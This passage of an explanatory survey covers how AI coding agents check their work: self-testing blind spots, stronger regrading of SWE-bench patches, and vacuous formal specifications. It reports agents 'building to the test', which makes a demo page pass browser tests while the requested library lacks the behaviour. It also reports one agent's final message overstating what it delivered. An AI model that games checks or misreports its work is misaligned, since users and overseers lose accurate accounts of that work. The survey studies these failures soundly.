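A mistake is harder for an agent to find in its own work when the same wrong assumption shapes both the work and the choice of tests. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address. Its pattern missed dates that came before the address, but the agent tested it, found nothing wrong and declared the task complete. The reviewer tried a line with the date first, and the agent then repaired the pattern and passed.

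Qwen3.7-Max made a similar oversight when it translated a program from COBOL, an old business language, to Python. The Python program passed the model's own comparisons on valid and invalid transactions. When the reviewer tried a subtraction that went below zero, the Python program wrote a minus sign that the original record format has no room for.

A reviewer may be more likely to adopt the worker's mistake after reading the worker's account of the task. Zhang and colleagues varied whether reviewers worked from the task's requirements alone or also considered the worker's assumptions and claims, and whether they saw only the changes or the record of the whole run.

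| The reviewer is guided by | Sees the changes only | Also sees the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements alone | +6.9 and +6.6 | +9.5 and +3.9 |
| Requirements and the worker's claims | +5.9 and +5.1 | +8.4 and +6.1 |

The first number in each cell is the gain in points on Terminal-Bench, and the second is the gain on SWE-bench Verified. Working from the requirements alone did better in three of the four comparisons, but only by 1.0 to 1.5 points, and did worse by 2.2 points in the fourth. Seeing the whole run helped on Terminal-Bench, whereas it would probably have hurt if the worker's reasoning usually misled the reviewer. Withholding the worker's account from the reviewer also cannot prevent both models from misreading the task in the same way, and these comparisons do not measure how often that happens.

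### Building to the test

Agents or reviewers chose the checks described so far. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a good check and studied how it affected their work. The agents had to rebuild an interactive data table, written for the web framework React, as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. A library is code that other programs call, so the instructions asked for standalone building blocks and ruled out a single demonstration page.

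The researchers had 222 tests that open a page in a browser, use the table and compare its behaviour with the original's. The original passes all 222, so no test requires behaviour that the original lacks. An agent that ran the tests saw each one's name and whether it passed, but not its code. A table has no visible behaviour until a page displays it, so the tests have to run on a demonstration page that is supposed to use the library.

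The experiment tested two commercial agents, GitHub's Copilot command-line tool running Claude Opus 4.7 and the same tool running GPT-5.5. Each agent did the task three times in each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In one condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In another, it could run them, and the researchers described them in its instructions as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the researchers removed this warning and some other guidance.

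After each run, the researchers also examined the code for four features of the table: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving between cells with the keyboard. A feature failed this audit if the demonstration page used its own copy of the behaviour instead of the library's.

| Condition | Claude's scores out of 222 | GPT's scores out of 222 | Runs in which at least one feature failed the audit |
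|---|---|---|---|
| No tests during the work | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Tests, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Tests, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 5 of 6 |

Agents without the tests delivered real but incomplete libraries. Agents that used the tests delivered pages that behaved almost perfectly, but in seven of those runs the library lacked some of that behaviour or contained it in an unused copy. The GPT run that scored 161 had the tests available but never ran them, and its library passed the audit.

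To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues replaced library functions with empty ones and reran the relevant tests, which amounts to a mutation test. Two runs had each scored 222, including 29 out of 29 on resizing. After the replacement, one failed 12 of the 29 resizing tests, while the other still passed them all because its page had never called the library. The researchers emptied 12 unused copies of the library, and none of these changes affected the score.

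The researchers call this "building to the test" and distinguish it from cheating. The agents could not read the tests, and they did not tamper with them or exploit an error in them. They made the page do what the tests required. In reward hacking, as the term is used here, a system gets a good score from a faulty measure without showing the behaviour that the measure is supposed to detect. These tests correctly checked whether the page behaved like the original, but the user had asked for a library, and the tests were not suited to checking whether the library behaved that way.

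That distinction explains how the agents got their scores, but does not excuse what they reported. One GPT run produced a single file of 1,758 lines with no library. Its final message still listed standalone table components, sorting, selection and resizing, along with the number of tests passed, which would mislead a user who relied on it.

Having the tests also seems to have led Claude to leave out its own. Every Claude run without them included 10 or 11 test files of its own, but none of the six Claude runs with them did, even when the library itself was sound. Eighteen runs of one task cannot show how common any of this is, and the conditions with and without the warning also differed in other ways.

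### Telling agents to write more tests, or fewer

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) opens with a comparison that casts doubt on telling agents to write more tests as a remedy for weak checking. With the same simple harness on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files in 83.0% of the tasks and solved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them in 0.6% and solved 71.8%.

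Within a single model, the rate of test writing also differed little between solved and unsolved tasks. Claude wrote tests in 84% of the tasks it solved and 79% of those it did not, and it wrote more test files on average in the tasks it failed (4.1, against 3.3 in those it solved). These comparisons don't show whether the tests helped, because a hard bug may lead an agent both to write more tests and to fail.

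The researchers therefore changed the instructions of four models, either to encourage new tests or to discourage them, and measured success with the benchmark's hidden tests. The instructions strongly affected whether agents wrote tests but changed the outcome of few tasks. Encouraging tests could increase the number of model calls and the amount of text processed without solving more tasks. Discouraging them substantially reduced this computation but modestly lowered the success rate.

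The contents of the tests may explain part of this. Earlier studies of public repositories counted assertions in tests that agents submitted. The tests here were working files that agents wrote while debugging, and they printed values much more often than they asserted anything. A line that prints the amount paid out can expose a double refund only if the agent reads the number and knows it should be 50. The agent is then the test oracle, so if it misunderstands the task, that affects how it reads the output as well as the code it writes.

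Checking may still be useful despite this result. The agents could run the project's existing tests, and the researchers counted only Python files with typical test names, so a short command that tried out the repaired function would not count as a test. The experiment also used hidden tests for the current bug to measure success, so it did not measure whether a test left in the project might catch a later mistake.

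### Checks that confirm only what they already allow

An agent may also have to write a check for work that other agents will do later, for example to select training data. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models do this. For each of 222 tasks, a model saw the instructions and the environment and wrote a program to pass or fail any proposed solution. The researchers then ran these programs on a total of 4,993 hidden solutions that they had already determined to be correct or incorrect. These included unusual but valid solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

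The score is the percentage of valid solutions accepted plus the percentage of invalid ones rejected, minus 100. A program that accepts every solution or rejects every solution therefore scores zero. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. Every model rejected invalid solutions more reliably than it accepted valid ones, with acceptance rates of 21% to 70% and rejection rates of 79% to 96%.

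The high rejection rates are less impressive than they look. In the detailed records for nine models, 88% to 96% of wrongly rejected solutions were rejected by checks that failed every solution to their task, right or wrong. Such a check cannot distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, just as an empty test suite cannot, because it passes everything.

The models could try out their checks before submitting them, but a faulty check could still pass these trials, as happened with a bug in Django. GPT-6 Astra wrote a check that ran tests on a proposed repair but also rejected repairs that touched certain source files, which the task did not forbid. The model then wrote a correct repair in the file `query.py` and a wrong one, and tried the check on both. After it fixed several technical problems in the check, the correct repair passed and the wrong one failed, as intended.

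| Proposed repair | Valid | Result of the check | Tried by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in `query.py` | Yes | Pass | Yes |
| Wrong | No | Fail | Yes |
| Correct, in an `__init__.py` file | Yes | Fail | No |

Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. The agent confirms that the check accepts a solution it has chosen, but never examines whether the check's other conditions follow from the task. Testing ten more correct repairs in `query.py` would not have exposed the unjustified restriction, because they would all have passed. Testing more wrong repairs would not have exposed it either, because a wrong repair may fail both for a good reason and because of the restriction, and the agent sees only that it failed.

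Testers can catch conditions that the task doesn't require by tracing each condition back to the task, then running the check on a correct repair that varies something the task leaves open, such as which file is changed. In the shop example, a check that requires all changes to be in the refund function would wrongly reject a repair that makes the database block a second payment. Testing the check on one such repair would reveal the error.

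The researchers examined 16 faulty checks closely. Eight had passed confirmatory self-tests. The agent submitted the other eight without ever seeing them accept a complete solution. One of those eight was for a simulated bank. The agent's list of allowed tools left out a harmless query that the task permitted, so the check rejected all nine valid solutions. The agent tried once to run a correct solution, but it had already used up its 20 permitted executions.

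Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort did not solve the problem. The overall score changed by about one point or less, and many more runs used up their executions. The researchers chose the 16 checks, all from GPT-6 Astra, to explain failures, so the checks illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how common it is.

### Doing nothing must fail

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a harness for writing checks. The harness gives the agent nine short rules, one of which requires a check to fail any attempt that does nothing or only claims success. For an attempt that does nothing, this is the same as requiring the check to fail when it is run before the work begins.

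On three of the study's benchmarks, the harness runs the finished check itself instead of relying on the agent to follow the rule. If the check passes work known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, the agent gets one chance to rewrite the check. The new version replaces the old one only if it does better in the same trial. Otherwise the harness delivers the original, so it can still deliver a vacuous check. On a fourth benchmark, τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the trial only confirms that the check loads.

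The rule is awkward to apply to some customer service tasks. If a customer demands a refund that the shop's policy does not allow, an agent that correctly refuses leaves the database unchanged, and so does an agent that never replies. On 23 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the official check gave full marks to an agent that did nothing, because the right solution changed no data and the check set no requirements for the agent's messages. To follow the rule on such tasks, a check has to verify that the conversation contains the refusal.

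The researchers measured how well the generated checks agreed with official ones, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Removing all nine rules lowered agreement from 0.79 to 0.25 on τ²-bench, but changed it by only 0.03 on SWE-bench Verified. Because the comparison removes all the rules together, it does not isolate the effect of the rule about doing nothing. Much of the loss on τ²-bench came from checks rejecting more correct work, which that rule would not prevent.

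Because a check that fails every solution would obey the rule, Veritas has a companion rule that a correct solution must pass even if its form differs from what the check's writer expected. Agents found this second rule harder to satisfy. On Terminal-Bench, the checks written with Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

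## Accepted patches tested again with stronger tests

Several of these experiments counted a bug as fixed if the agent's work passed the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified, but wrong work can pass hidden tests too. To measure how often this happens, researchers run stronger tests on work that the hidden tests accepted and count the failures.

Testing accepted patches again with stronger tests estimates the share of passing work that is wrong, not the false-accept rate α. The estimate is too low if the stronger tests still miss faults, and too high if they reject correct work.

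SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 widely used Python projects, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026). OpenAI selected 500 of these tasks for SWE-bench Verified. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or request that the project's developers have since dealt with. The agent receives the issue and the old code and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The developers' own solution is the reference patch, and the grading tests come from the same pull request. The agent doesn't see these tests, so it can't fit its code to their results as the agents with the React table did.

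### What the fail-then-pass rule excludes

Some of a task's tests must fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is applied. This rule, usually called "fail-to-pass", excludes an empty suite, which has no test that could fail. It also excludes a test of something that already worked, and a test without an assertion unless the old code crashes. A test that rejects everything is excluded because it would fail on the reference patch too.

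However, the rule compares only two versions of the program, so it gives little indication of whether the tests would pass on a third. Suppose the shop pays out 100 when it owes 50. A test asserting that the total is not 100 would fail before the repair and pass after it, but it would also pass if the repaired function paid out 75 or nothing.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) gives a real example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy left out the brackets around some denominators when it printed a formula, which changed the formula's meaning. The reference patch corrected the faulty condition in the printing code. A wrong patch left that condition alone and simplified the formula first, so that the troublesome pattern did not appear. Three tests judge these versions differently:

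| What the test asserts | Old code | Reference patch | Wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact output for two formulas | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The output differs from the known wrong text | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The output is one particular simplified formula | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The rule excludes the third test but accepts the second, which can't tell the two patches apart.

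That difference matters when an agent uses a test as a guide. In the same study, researchers gave an agent generated tests that satisfied the rule, using 1,104 issue-test pairs. They split the tests into halves by how many wrong patches each test accepted that the project's own tests rejected. The stricter half raised the agent's success rate from 67.3% to 75.8%. With the laxer half, the rate stayed at 69.5%.

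The study also measured the risk that an agent's code and test share a mistake. When one agent wrote both in the same run, both were wrong in 19.9% of cases, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent.

### Patches that deleted the problem

Researchers encountered the same weakness before language models wrote patches. Early automated program repair systems, such as GenProg, RSRepair and AE, generated candidate patches and accepted those that passed a test suite. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches reported for the three systems.

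Most of the reported patches did not produce correct outputs even for the inputs in the test suite, because of errors in the original experiments. The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were wrong and amounted to a single edit that deleted functionality. In the shop example, deleting the line that pays the customer would end double refunds and pass any test that checks only that there is no second payment.

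Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality. Kali found at least as many patches that passed the test suites, and at least as many correct patches, as the three earlier systems. A large number of passing patches therefore did not show that a system could write the missing code.

### A fix that stopped halfway

A patch can also do part of the job correctly and leave out the rest. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in the web framework Django (task django-11276). Django's `escape` function takes characters that have a special meaning in web pages and replaces them with codes. The task was to change the format of those codes. A second function, `urlize`, has to convert the codes back before it turns web addresses in a text into links.

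The developers updated both functions. An agent called Trae updated only `escape`, so `urlize` still expected the old format. In simplified form, the project's test contained the first of these two assertions but not the second:

```python
assert escape(text) == text_with_new_codes
assert urlize(address_with_new_codes) == expected_address
```

The first assertion satisfies the fail-then-pass rule, and its expected value is right. Trae's patch passes it because no test runs the path through `urlize`. With the second assertion added, the reference patch still passes and Trae's fails.

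Li and colleagues found the missing assertion with PROBE, a program that applies mutation testing to the reference patch:

1. PROBE makes variants of the reference patch that should behave differently. Fixed rules produce some of them, for example by swapping "and" and "or". A language model, GPT-5-mini, writes others that resemble a developer's plausible mistake.
2. It runs the original tests on each variant. A variant that passes reveals behaviour that the tests leave open.
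3. It asks the model for new tests that the reference patch should pass and the surviving variant should fail.
4. It runs the new tests and keeps those that do both, provided they also pass on rewritten versions of the reference patch that behave the same way.

In the Django task, the surviving variant had a change in `urlize`.

At least one variant survived in 385 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 77%. The fixed rules produced survivors in only 50 tasks, while the language model produced them in 380. The model could read the existing tests and was told to write variants likely to pass them, so ordinary mistakes would pass fewer test suites. Any equivalent mutants that PROBE's filters missed would make the 77% figure too high.

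The researchers examined 77 of these tasks by hand to see why a variant had survived:

| Reason | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests try too few inputs | 43 | They try one security setting of several |
| They skip a path that the patch changed | 15 | They run a custom version of a method but not the default |
| Their assertions are too weak | 13 | They check the contents of a result but not its type |
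| They run in too clean an environment | 6 | No password is set beforehand |

Weak assertions explain only about one case in six. The studies of public repositories judged tests mostly by their assertions, a method that would miss most of the gaps in this table because a test can compare exact values and still use only the easy input.

PROBE kept 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks. Li and colleagues ran them on the accepted patches of ten leading agents, and the agents' scores fell by between 4.2 and 9.0 percentage points. The new tests rejected 329 of about 3,850 accepted patches, or 8.5%. Two of the researchers inspected 66 of the rejected patches and judged all of them wrong, although the paper mentions one ambiguous case. Two further runs of the whole procedure rejected 312 and 353 patches, so the total does not depend much on chance.

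### One accepted patch in five

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher figure for the same benchmark in *SWE-ABS*. Their stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 accepted patches from 30 agents.

Yu and colleagues distinguish two weaknesses in the original tests. In a coverage gap, the tests never run some of the code that the patch affects, as with `urlize`. In a semantic blind spot, the tests run the code but still pass when it behaves wrongly.

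The paper's example of a blind spot is another Django task, which concerns the program that connects to a PostgreSQL database. The new code must supply the password as an environment variable, which has to be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test uses a password that is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed it. All 25 failed a new test with passwords of other types. The issue, at least as the paper summarises it, does not mention such passwords, so a reader could argue that those patches did what the issue asked and the reference patch went further.

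The procedure has one stage for each weakness. In the first stage, GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, then loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch. A program traces which nearby lines affect the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 writes further tests for any of those nearby lines that no test has run.

The second stage uses mutants, or altered versions, of the reference patch. Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the reference. The model then writes a test to reject any mutant that passes despite behaving differently, and loosens any test that an equivalent mutant fails.

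The first new tests alone lowered the agents' scores by an average of 10.3 points. The coverage step, which made the tests run more of the code, added little by itself, increasing the average drop to 11.3 points. The mutants increased it to 14.6.

Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both regraded these five agents:

| Agent | Original score | With PROBE's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
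| Trae with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

In the SWE-ABS ranking of 30 agents, Trae fell from first place to fifth and live-SWE-agent rose from second to first. All 30 agents changed position. With PROBE's tests, Trae would still lead these five. Rovo Dev ranks last of the five in both studies, although it was tied for third with EPAM's agent on the original tests. A lead of one or two points on the original tests is therefore weak evidence that one agent repairs bugs better than another.

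Trae's scores also give a rough value for α. Trae passed 394 of the 500 tasks with the original tests, and 311 after SWE-ABS strengthened them. Suppose the stronger tests judged every accepted patch correctly and the original tests rejected only wrong patches. Then 189 of Trae's patches were wrong, and the original tests accepted 83 of them, so α was 44%. The same calculation with PROBE's result gives 32 out of 138, or 23%. Both calculations use the same agent and original tests, so the difference comes from how the researchers found the errors.

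Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues repeated the procedure on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark where the best agent had solved only 45.9% of the tasks. The agents' scores on those 150 fell by an average of 16.5 points.

### Why the estimates differ

Two earlier studies, both summarised by Martinez and Franch, gave lower estimates of wrong accepted patches than SWE-ABS. Aleithan and colleagues reviewed one agent's patches by hand, and Wang and colleagues studied three repair systems on SWE-bench Verified.

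| Study | Patches | Share wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Accepted patches from three systems | 7.8% |
| Li and colleagues | About 3,850 accepted patches from ten agents | 8.5% |
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 patches from SWE-Agent with GPT-4 | 12.75% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 accepted patches from 30 agents | 19.8% |

These figures come from samples with different mixes of agents, so they don't show a trend over time or a range around one true value. A weak agent may make mistakes that are easier to catch than a strong agent's. The standard for a wrong patch can also vary. Li and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues for a figure of 29.6% on the same benchmark, far above the 7.8% in the other summary, so the two figures may measure different things.

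The same patches can lose more or fewer points depending on the method used to add tests. Both new studies also tested UTBoost, an earlier program that adds tests to SWE-bench. It lowered Trae's score by 1.0 point in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, and by 3.2 points when Li and colleagues ran it with GPT-5-mini. The results of SWE-ABS also depended on the model used. On 50 tasks, the average drop was 19.4 points with GPT-5 and 15.9 with GLM-4.7.

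Li and colleagues also compared which patches the two programs rejected. PROBE rejected 329 and UTBoost 129, but only 14 patches were rejected by both. Together they rejected 444, or 11.5% of the accepted patches. If nearly all these rejections are right, each program missed most of the wrong patches the other found. The small overlap could also mean that one of the programs rejects many correct patches.

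### When stronger tests reject correct work

Adding tests to a suite can't lower the false-reject rate β and may raise it, because a patch must then pass the new tests as well as the old ones. The risk of rejecting correct patches is considerable here because the new tests come from a single reference patch. A model that reads that patch may write a test that requires its exact error message, even though the issue would allow any clear wording.

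Lu, Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of error in agent-written tests in *SWEPATCHTEST* (2026). They collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 tasks in ten programming languages, then ran each agent's tests on them. The official tests decided which patches were correct, so any errors in those tests carry over into the results. To limit this, they first removed tasks whose official tests looked too weak or too dependent on one solution.

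GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected the largest share of incorrect patches, 88.6% on average, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.1% and accepted 76.5%. A pass from GPT-5.6 Sol's tests is stronger evidence, since it multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by about 4.4, compared with about 3 for Claude's. But because its tests also reject about half of the correct patches, a failure is much weaker evidence that a patch is wrong.

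GPT-5.6 Sol also had the highest rate of writing tests that satisfied the fail-then-pass rule, accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one. Its tests did all three on 9.2% of the tasks, although they satisfied the fail-then-pass rule on 59.3%.

One of its tests shows both errors. The task concerned Caddy, a web server, and a setting called `default_bind` that lists the addresses on which the server listens. The model's test required an error when the list was empty, which the issue did not ask for, so it rejected a correct patch. It also ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests checked, so it accepted a patch that those tests rejected. According to Lu and colleagues, the issue does not specify the order either. The official tests may therefore be too strict on that point.

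PROBE guards against overly strict tests mainly by rewriting the reference patches, for example by renaming variables or replacing one kind of loop with another, and discarding any new test that then fails. This step and a language model's review of the remaining tests together removed 23% of the candidates. The rewriting detects tests that depend on how the code looks, but not tests that require an unnecessary behaviour, because every rewritten version has that behaviour too. A test for the exact error message, for instance, would pass on all of them, so only the language model or a person could identify it as too strict.

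SWE-ABS loosens tests in both of its stages, but a manual inspection of all 500 tasks still found 53 with new tests that were too specific to the reference patch. The researchers corrected those tests by hand. The 2,184 rejections include results from the corrected tests, and without the 53 tasks there would be 1,683. Nearly a quarter of the rejections therefore depend on the researchers' corrections. Even without those rejections, at least 15% of the accepted patches would still have failed.

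The original tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks in February and July 2026 found tests that reject correct solutions. Regrading cannot correct this error because it covers only patches that passed the original tests. Trae's patches failed the original tests on 106 tasks, and neither study checked whether any of those patches were correct. Its 62.2% is therefore the share of tasks on which it passed both sets of tests, and its real success rate could be higher or lower.

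## Proofs against empty or weak specifications

Even a strengthened test suite checks only a finite number of inputs. In formal verification, a tool tries to prove that a program meets a specification for every input the specification allows. If the proof succeeds, the program cannot violate the specification, provided the tool is correct and its assumptions are true. The proof's value to a user depends on what the specification requires.

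*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form of a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A `requires` clause, or precondition, sets conditions on the input, and an `ensures` clause, or postcondition, gives the guarantees about the output. The program's author also has to supply hints for the proof, such as a loop invariant, a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop. Dafny passes the resulting formulas to an automatic solver and reports any that the solver could not prove.

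The hints can be longer than the program. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) shows a C function that adds an item to the end of a list. The function has 16 lines of code, and its proof needs 34 lines of supporting material. The specification requires only that the function receive a list that doesn't loop back on itself and return another such list. That helps rule out memory errors, but a function that returned the original list unchanged would also meet the specification.

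### A sorting function that need not sort

Suppose an agent has to write a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, and delivers this:

```dafny
predicate Sorted(s: seq<int>) {
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
}

method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures true
{
  b := [7];
}
```

The predicate is a named condition that holds when no number in the list is larger than a later one. The method takes a list `a` and returns a list `b`. Its postcondition is `true`, which holds whatever `b` is, so Dafny accepts a method that always returns a list containing only 7. It would also accept the method with no `ensures` clause.

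Stricter postconditions exclude more wrong functions:

| What the postcondition requires of the output | A wrong function that still verifies | Its output for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (`true`) | Always returns [7] | [7] |
| It is sorted | Returns an empty list | [] |
| It is sorted and as long as the input | Returns only zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| It is sorted and contains the same numbers, however often | Drops repeated numbers | [1, 3] |
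| It is sorted and contains each number as often as the input does | None | |

An empty list counts as sorted because it has no two numbers in the wrong order. The requirement in the last row allows only one output for each input, since a collection of whole numbers has only one ascending order. In Dafny, that requirement is `Sorted(b)` together with `multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, where a multiset records how often each number occurs.

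Published specifications can have the same gaps. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers into a third. The specification fixes only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of that length would satisfy it.

A precondition can make even the right postcondition worthless:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
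  requires |a| < 0
  ensures Sorted(b)
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
{
  b := [7];
}
```

`|a|` is the length of the list. No list has a negative length, so the guarantee covers no input and Dafny accepts the function. Another Dafny method that called `Sort` would expose the mistake, because Dafny would require a proof that the list has a negative length. But Dafny can translate verified code into Python, and Python code can call `Sort` without that proof.

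A precondition can also be too narrow without being impossible to satisfy. With `requires |a| <= 1`, a function that returns its input unchanged would pass verification, because a list of at most one number is already sorted.

### Detecting a specification that excludes nothing

If P is the precondition and Q the postcondition, a successful proof establishes that

```
for every input x:  P(x) → Q(x, output for x)
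```

Every program meets this specification if P is never true or Q is always true. The first case is the same fault as a program passing the requirement that a grant follow every request because no request ever occurs.

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) check for both faults by having the verifier Verus try to prove that P is always false or that Q is always true. They ran this check on 7,081 Rust programs for which language models had written specifications and proofs that Verus accepted. Only 104 of the specifications (1.5%) had either fault.

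Many more were too weak or too strict. When the researchers tested the programs and their specifications on concrete inputs and outputs, 23.6% failed at least one case. One specification, for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection, required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so for [1, 2] and [3] it allowed [9].

Wang and colleagues also tried to prove each specification equivalent to a reference for the same task, and succeeded for 46.8% of them. Some of the others may still be correct, because a failed proof attempt doesn't show that two specifications differ. The researchers also reviewed 61 suspicious references out of 762 and found likely defects in 36.

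Counting accepted programs can favour a system that writes weak specifications. With GPT-4o, Verus accepted programs from the system AutoVerus on 77.0% of the tasks and from another system, StarVerus, on 73.4%. But 12.6% of AutoVerus's specifications had a postcondition that was always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

In hardware, *LASA* discards vacuous properties. GPT-4o wrote 450 security properties for eight chip components, of which 377 were correct. The vacuity check removed 20 of the correct ones, or about 5%. For example, a property that requires a counter above 1 to be one lower at the next clock tick is vacuous if the counter is stuck at 0 or 1, because the property is never triggered and so always passes.

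Judging by the published prompts, the language model itself makes this decision. It receives nine theorems about vacuity and has to label each property, but several of the theorems concern how long a vacuity check takes, not which properties are vacuous. The 20 properties are therefore ones that a model labeled vacuous. A model checker could determine whether the example is vacuous by searching for an execution in which the counter exceeds 1. Discarding the property may also mean missing a fault in the chip, if the counter should exceed 1 but never does.

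### Acceptance, binding and fidelity

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single figure for "verified" programs hides three separate questions, which they call failure surfaces:

1. Acceptance: did the verifier report success?
2. Binding: does the proof refer to the specification that somebody wrote for the task?
3. Fidelity: does that specification capture what the user wanted?

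The second question arises because some systems put the specification and the program in separate files. If an agent defines a precise condition for correct sorting in one file but leaves it out of the method's postcondition in the other, Dafny does not try to prove that the method meets the condition.

To measure binding, the researchers wrote a program that looks for at least one `ensures` clause containing the name of a predicate or function from the specification file. This takes less than 10 milliseconds and needs no proof. It examines only names, so it can be wrong in both directions:

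| Postcondition of the sorting method | Passes the binding check | Excludes the empty list |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| The full requirement, written out in the method's own file | No | Yes |
| `Good(a, b)`, defined in the specification file as `true` | Yes | No |
| `SortedCopy(a, b)`, defined there as the full requirement | Yes | Yes |

Vempaty and colleagues applied the check to a system designed by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, which has a model write a program in Dafny and then translates it into Python. They ran the system with Claude Opus 4.7 on three collections of short programming tasks, with ten attempts at each task.

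| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any `ensures` clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that passed the binding check | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The second row is more informative because it doesn't depend on where the requirement is written. On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny still proved some things about them, such as that they finish running, but nothing general about whether their answers are right.

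The example in the system's instructions probably explains much of this. It contains a method without a postcondition and a main program with `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Claude produced programs of the same form. Most of them also appeared to be correct, since 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed that benchmark's basic tests. Those test results, rather than the proof, would give a user good reason to trust the programs.

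To study fidelity, the researchers ran their own system, VCG, which rejects any program that fails the binding check, on two collections of tasks in Rust. They then ran hidden tests on the fully verified programs. In the first collection, 124 of 1,080 programs (11.5%) failed, and in the second, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Mistakes in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also cause a failure, so these are not exact rates of bad specifications.

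Examining the specifications directly gave a worse result. For the 1,316 programs in the second collection that had verified and passed the hidden tests, the researchers turned each postcondition into a small program and checked whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. They also checked each precondition. Only 535 programs (40.7%) passed all of these checks. The other 781 gave correct answers in the hidden tests, but their specifications did not match the task.

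### Specifications for real bug reports

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, reached a more favourable conclusion about formal specifications, using the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. They first measured how much the hidden tests miss. Claude Opus 4.8 produced patches that passed these tests on 85.0% of the tasks. For each passing patch, a language model then tried to write a new test that the developers' patch would pass and Claude's would fail. Only 58.2% of the tasks still had a patch with no known difference in behaviour from the developers' patch.

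The paper describes the 26.8-point gap as 26.8% of the passing patches, but it is 26.8% of all 500 tasks and 31.5% of the patches that had passed. Both figures are higher than the 8.5% and 19.8% from the earlier regrading of accepted patches. As with that regrading, some of the rejected patches may be acceptable, because a bug report can allow more than the developers' solution does.

The researchers then gave agents access to the developers' patch and the hidden tests for every task and had them write a formal specification. One task involved a bug in Matplotlib, a charting library, that cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the box around the chart to contain every point and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, an enormous box would pass, much as an empty list passes a check that only requires a list to be sorted.

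Each specification had to accept a correct version of the code and reject both the original faulty version and small mutations of the correct one. Language models also tried to find wrong programs that the specification would accept. Proving everything that the changed code calls would take too much work, so the specifications rely on assumptions about unchanged functions. The researchers tested these assumptions by running those functions.

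Supplying the finished specification raised Claude's success on the hidden tests from 85.0% to an average of 95.1% across three formal languages. Telling it only which files and functions to change raised the rate to 88.2%, so most of the gain had other sources, including information missing from the bug reports. One report about scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, proposed limiting some thresholds to at most 1, but the developers' fix added a threshold of infinity, which the hidden test requires. A specification that matches the test therefore has to reveal the infinite threshold. The researchers found such unavoidable hints in 11 to 37 of the 500 tasks, depending on the language.

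### Formal specifications and structured prose

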